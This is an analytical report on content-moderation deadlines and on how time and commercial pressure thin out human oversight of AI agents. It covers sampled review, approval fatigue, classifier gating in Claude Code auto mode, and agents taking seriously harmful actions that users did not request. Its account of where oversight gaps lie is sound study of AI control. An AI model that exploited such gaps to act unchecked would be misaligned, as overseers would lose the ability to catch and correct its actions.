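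The shortage of reviewers changed moderation within weeks, even in countries that had no deadline. This does not rule out an effect from deadlines, since a 24-hour limit gives a platform with few reviewers a further reason to let software decide instead of letting its queue grow. But YouTube chose to rely on software worldwide and explained the choice by the risk of leaving harmful videos up, a concern it would have had without any law.

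Digital-rights advocates feared that the emergency arrangements would become permanent. York and McSherry set out their demands in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable* (2020). Six years later, they concluded that automated moderation was here to stay.

### Meta searches less, then replaces reviewers

In January 2025, Meta said it would continue to search for illegal content and severe violations of its rules, but would rely more on user reports before acting on milder ones. The company estimated that 10% to 20% of the millions of items it had removed each day in December 2024 might have been mistakes. It switched off some automated systems, raised the confidence threshold for others to remove a post, and in some cases added more layers of review.

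Meta then found less content before users reported it. Facebook removed 3.4 million items of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved by then, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a total reduction of more than 75%.

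SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, objected that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. The objection is correct. If a company makes 1,000 removals, 150 of them wrong, and then halves its removals without becoming more accurate, its mistakes fall to 75. But accuracy also seems to have improved. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct removals worldwide at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, compared with the 80% to 90% implied by the December 2024 estimate. This improvement is much smaller than the fall in mistakes, though the two accuracy estimates may not use the same method.

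It is less clear how much more harmful content users saw. Meta reported that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of what people viewed to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025, and that bullying rose slightly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that threats and hate speech had increased fourfold, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta had also rewritten its hate speech rules to allow some attacks on immigrants and LGBTQ people, so its figures leave out posts that the campaigners may well have counted.

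The reversal shows that much of Meta's earlier automation was voluntary. The company turned off part of its software even though no removal deadline had changed. It kept searching for illegal content, the only kind the deadlines cover. This is consistent with laws setting a minimum level of automation and companies deciding how far to go beyond it.

Meta next automated more of the review itself. By early 2025, the company was using large language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models classified them with high confidence as breaking no rule. In December, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a move to newer models over the next few years, with less human review wherever software could easily do the work. In March 2026, the company said it would rely less on outside firms that supply moderators.

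The change then happened quickly. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, from heise online, cites a June 2026 Financial Times report that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned to let them handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. In November, employees told the Guardian that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, as quoted in Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026).

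Meta and its employees disagree about how well the new systems work. In Meta's tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, employees said that the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Both could be right, because average accuracy depends mostly on widely used languages and simple cases, and it can improve while accuracy in a less common language gets worse. Meta has not published accuracy figures by language that would settle this.

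Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company made the change to catch more severe and illegal content, stop more scams, respond faster to events and make fewer mistakes. The document does not mention removal deadlines. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. The new systems could therefore help Meta meet a deadline when it has no reviewer on duty for a language, whether or not it adopted them for that purpose.

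### Weighing the other causes

The volume of content best explains why platforms automate detection. Users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of items every quarter, far too many to search by hand. When Facebook explained its software to the US Senate, it described the problem as finding the small fraction of content that is terrorist on a platform with more than two billion monthly users.

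Volume explains automated decisions less well, because a large company could pay people to check what its software finds. Cost explains them better. The Financial Times' anonymous sources said that Meta wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its investments in AI, which Meta denies. Their account is not conclusive, but savings on that scale would far exceed the cost of complying with the German Act, and even its maximum fine.

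Advertisers may have mattered most at the start. In March 2017, AT&T, Verizon and other large companies suspended their advertising on YouTube after press reports that ads were appearing beside extremist videos. YouTube began using machine learning against such videos three months later. The German parliament was debating its bill at the same time, so the timing fits either advertisers or the bill as the cause.

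Harm to reviewers is a good reason to automate some of the work, and Meta has cited it. The company wants software to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. But Facebook had already agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health, and it kept using large numbers of reviewers for years afterwards. Concern for reviewers probably strengthened the case for automation without determining its timing.

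Improvements in the technology explain the timing of automation better than the deadlines do. Software could match known terrorist videos in 2017, recognised much more hate speech by 2020, and could replace many reviewers by 2026. Each expansion of automation followed one of these improvements, while the German deadlines stayed the same until their repeal. Technical progress does not give companies a motive to automate, but it makes acting on their existing motives cheaper.

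On this evidence, deadlines did not start automated moderation on the large platforms. The threat of legislation probably helped speed up work on terrorist content, alongside pressure from advertisers and the public. The EU's rule may have had a similar effect on companies that receive removal orders, as some officials and civil society experts told the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The German Act could have accelerated the spread of software for moderating hate speech, but nobody has measured by how much. There is little sign that companies have used deadlines merely as a pretext for automation, since Meta justifies its latest and largest step without mentioning them. The largest platforms would probably be about as automated today without deadlines. The effect on small hosts could be greater, because they have fewer other reasons to buy such tools, but there is hardly any data on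 them.

A better answer would require platforms' internal records from 2017 and 2018, showing the language and type of violation for each removal, and whether a person or software made the decision. It would help to compare posts in German with posts in a language not subject to a national deadline, such as Italian. Comparing Germany with Austria would not be enough, because software built for German posts works in both countries.

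Suppose the share of hate speech removals decided by software rose from 10% to 40% in German and from 10% to 30% in Italian. The German share would have risen ten points more, but Facebook might have invested more in that language. The Act did not cover spam, so it probably would not explain a difference there. If the automated share of spam removals also rose four points more in German than in Italian, the Act's likely effect on hate speech removals would be about six points.

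Even this would measure the combined effect of the fines, complaint forms and time limit. To isolate the effect of the deadline's length, researchers could study India's recent cut in the time limit for official orders from 36 hours to three. If people checked most orders before the change and software carried them out afterwards, the shorter deadline would be the most likely cause.

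## Time limits on the people who oversee AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, such as running code or sending messages. Its overseer may approve each action in advance, approve only a plan, or check the finished work. An overseer with too little time faces much the same choice as a moderator who hasn't read a post when the deadline for removing it is about to expire.

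A platform under a removal deadline can be penalized for waiting, whereas a company can often hold an AI agent's action until someone has checked it. Time pressure therefore threatens oversight mainly when holding the action would cause losses or break the law. A legal deadline on the agent's task can have that effect, as can a fast-moving attacker or an employer who wants the work finished sooner. Legal deadlines on the overseers themselves, such as duties to report AI incidents, have much less of this effect.

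### How many reviewers a thousand agents need

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which takes 20 consequential actions an hour, and a person needs two minutes to check one action. The same calculation as for users' notices gives 20,000 × 2/60, or about 667 reviewers on shift. Covering every hour of the week would take about 2,800 employees. These numbers are invented to give a sense of the cost. If reviewers earned $20 an hour, checking would add about $13 to the cost of each hour an agent works, and people who can judge code or contracts usually earn far more than $20.

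If the company hires only 100 reviewers, the result depends on whether agents must wait for approval before their next step. Agents that wait stop adding to the queue, whereas users keep sending notices to a platform however long its queue is. The 100 reviewers can check 3,000 actions an hour, so each waiting agent completes three actions an hour instead of 20. The company still checks every action and misses no deadline, but it loses 85% of the agents' output, which gives it a strong reason to check less.

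| What people check | Reviewers on shift |
|---|---|
| Every action, at two minutes each | 667 |
| One plan per agent per hour, at ten minutes each | 167 |
| One finished task per agent every eight hours, at 30 minutes each | 63 |
| One action in 20, chosen by software, at two minutes each | 34 |

The options that take less of reviewers' time all have gaps. A person who approves a plan doesn't see whether the agent keeps to it. Someone who checks finished work may find a mistake only after the agent has sent an email or deleted a file. If software picks out one action in 20 for review, nobody sees the other 19,000 an hour, so safety depends on how well the software chooses.

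### Tasks with a legal deadline

Content removal is the best-documented case, because software at Meta and other platforms already makes many removal decisions under legal time limits, although the limits are probably not the main reason platforms use it. An agent could go further and handle a whole removal order, from checking that it is genuine to notifying the uploader. If the provider waited for a person to approve the removal, it could miss the EU's one-hour limit. Leaving users' notices to an agent would be riskier, because the agent would also have to decide whether the content is illegal.

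Companies face similar deadlines for reporting data breaches and IT incidents. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the authorities. Under EU financial rules, a bank has four hours to send its first notice after classifying an IT incident as major. An agent could search the logs, estimate how many customers a breach affects and draft the notice. A manager who receives the draft in the 71st hour would have to send it with little review or file late.

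The manager may need only ten minutes to read the draft, but checking the log search behind it could take days. The manager might correct the wording and never learn that the agent overlooked a second stolen database. The data protection rules reduce this risk by letting companies supply details in stages, so a company can describe the count in its first notice as provisional. There appears to be no published case of a company sending an agent's unchecked notice because time was running out, so the effect of deadlines on the oversight of agents is still conjecture.

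### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Several newer rules limit how long an AI company can take to report that something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act sets such limits for providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 73, in the consolidated text of July 2026, gives a provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

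A separate EU code of practice covers general-purpose AI models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, companies that sign the code commit to reporting serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models. California's limit is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death, according to a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (*New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. That version kept a limit of 72 hours (legal briefing, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

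| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Main high-risk rules start in December 2027 | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions |
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign | 2 to 15 days |
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if death is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

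These deadlines apply to reporting, not to approving an agent's actions. A company can stop an agent, investigate for as long as it likes and still report on time. The AI Act accepts an incomplete first report if a complete one follows. Under the code of practice, a provider that lacks some information at first must record that fact, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

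Under the AI Act, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team that wants to fix an agent straight away therefore has to report first.

New York's limit is the shortest that applies to ordinary incidents, but developers may have some control over when it starts. In the December 2025 version, the 72 hours began when the developer determined that an incident had occurred, so a slow internal investigation could delay the start. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), developers can instead follow federal rules that the state regulator considers substantially equivalent or stricter. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must also send the regulator a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using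 their own models internally. These summaries are closer to the daily oversight of agents than incident reports are, but agents don't have to wait for them and they don't require reviewers to approve anything faster.

Reporting could still take time away from review. If five of a company's 20 reviewers spend three days reconstructing an incident, the other 15 each have a third more work. The company could avoid this by running fewer agents during those three days, so the law would not force it to skip any checks. Whether companies would do so is unknown.

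The AI Act sets one deadline for a decision, which gives public authorities seven days after receiving an incident report to take "appropriate measures". Under EU product law, these can include withdrawing a dangerous product from the market. Because the first report may be incomplete, officials might have to decide about a system while its provider is still finding out what happened. This deadline is closer to a removal deadline than any requirement the Act places on companies. It is still untested because the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems.

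### When attackers set the pace

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that the maintainers had planned a coordinated announcement, but details leaked early. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first known attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, and that mass activity began shortly after the fixes were released.

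In 2024, researchers found the bugs behind the emergency but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. In 2026, another team turned the bugs into working attacks with some help from AI. By 30 October, it was clear that website owners had largely escaped a wave of mass hacking.

For those owners, every hour of waiting was risky. Suppose one unchecked update in 500 breaks a site, at a cost of $10,000, and a review would always prevent this. Skipping the review then costs $20 on average. In a quiet week, waiting an hour for the review costs almost nothing, so the owner should wait. But if each hour without the fix carries a 1% chance of a break-in costing $50,000, the wait costs $500 on average, and even a careful owner with no legal deadline has good reason to let an agent install the update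 unchecked.

However, none of these accounts describes an agent installing the fixes without approval. They document how fast the attackers moved, and the effect on oversight is an inference. Other steps may have taken longer than approval. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to confirm they had installed it. An agent could do much of that searching without changing anything on a live server, so a person would have little reason to approve each step.

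One approval can also cover many identical actions, just as one decision about a video can cover all its copies. An operator with 5,000 servers who spent a minute approving each update would need 83 hours. If the operator tested the update on ten servers and then approved the rest as a batch, an hour might be enough. A site's owner can take the site offline until someone has checked the update, much as a platform can hide a post until someone has reviewed it. The downtime would matter little for a hobby forum, but it would seriously disrupt a hospital's booking system.

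The pressure would be greater if an attack were under way and an agent had to respond within minutes. The agent could disconnect a suspicious computer first and let a person check afterwards, since reconnecting it is easy. Deleting data or changing a medical device's settings is much harder to undo, so doing either without a person's check is harder to justify, even in an emergency.

### Commercial pressure not to wait

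The best evidence on skipped approvals comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask for permission before every command or file change. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 announcement of an alternative, these requests kept users from starting a large task and walking away. In "auto mode", a classifier checks each action instead and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking for approval.

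Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers in August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business users in auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Part of the difference may be because the most productive teams adopted auto mode first. Still, the prospect of 25% more output gives an employer a strong reason not to hold every action for review.

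Many users had stopped checking closely anyway, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". They approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, although they rejected 39% of its plans. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks altogether, which suggests impatience more directly.

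Anthropic tested whether people overseeing AI agents would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

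Human approval added almost nothing to the classifier's protection. Testers refused only six of the commands the classifier had let through, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and let 110 through.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing they cared about at risk. Engineers guarding their own company's database may well be more careful. Anthropic's figures from real use show the same pattern as the experiment, but they are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

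Anthropic mentions no time limit in the experiment, so repetition probably explains the failures better than a deadline does. At the company with 1,000 agents, each of the 667 reviewers would check 30 actions an hour and reach the 50th in an hour and 40 minutes. They could decide everything on time and still stop few dangerous actions. Adding reviewers would help only if each then had fewer actions to check, or if the company let them concentrate on the most serious ones.

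Some users already divide the work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who runs three or four sessions in parallel without approving each step. He switches back to approving the work himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, since the classifier does not catch everything.

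### What happened to code review at one company

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their output with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. As far as is known, the company set no time limit on individual reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and recorded who reviewed the code.

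The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of developers reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
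| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

People were doing more checking by the end, despite the impression these percentages give, but the number of pull requests had grown much faster. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number that received a person's written comments rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

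The added human reviews were mostly approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer consistently commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so the data cannot show how many approved changes without reading them carefully. Late in the study, the company also began to let software approve some changes by itself.

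Engineers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

The company could lawfully and safely hold a change until someone had read it. Reviewers did hold some, and AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to approval or rejection. The share of unreviewed code seems to have grown because the company wanted to keep output rising. This is evidence that commercial pressure can reduce human review without any legal deadline, although the study did not test what would have happened without the target.

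### Rules that require a person or a wait

Some rules instead make it unlawful to act too soon or without supervision. The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Organisations that use these systems must provide competent oversight, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026).

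These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to the National Law Review, the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the oversight duty starts on 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). An ordinary programming agent will probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

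Even then, the Act will not generally require a person to approve each action. Depending on the risks, an agent might comply if its overseer watches a summary screen and has a stop button. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

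The two-person rule forbids action until the check is complete, but it sets no minimum time for the check, so two hurried people could satisfy it. If each caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, and they worked independently, together they would catch about 25%. Comparing faces is a different task from the one Anthropic tested, so this only illustrates how little a second check adds if both reviewers are inattentive.

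In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a hold on a much larger scale. He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. He wants legislation to require a waiting period before developers use a new frontier model to improve the next one. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days. Unlike a removal deadline, this rule would punish a company for acting too early.

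The proposal is not law, and Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait, as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg sees the shorter period as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei replies that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the commitment hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half.

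A longer wait gives people more time to test a model but does not require them to use that time. Amodei's framework therefore also includes risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under the 14-day commitment, Anthropic can use the new model for other work during the wait, and can apparently continue capabilities research with older models. After the wait, the company still has to find enough people to check what the new model's agents do.

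Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. It says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. This is closer to holding an action until someone has checked it, because the delay depends on a result as well as a date. However, Anthropic alone decides whether the result is good enough.
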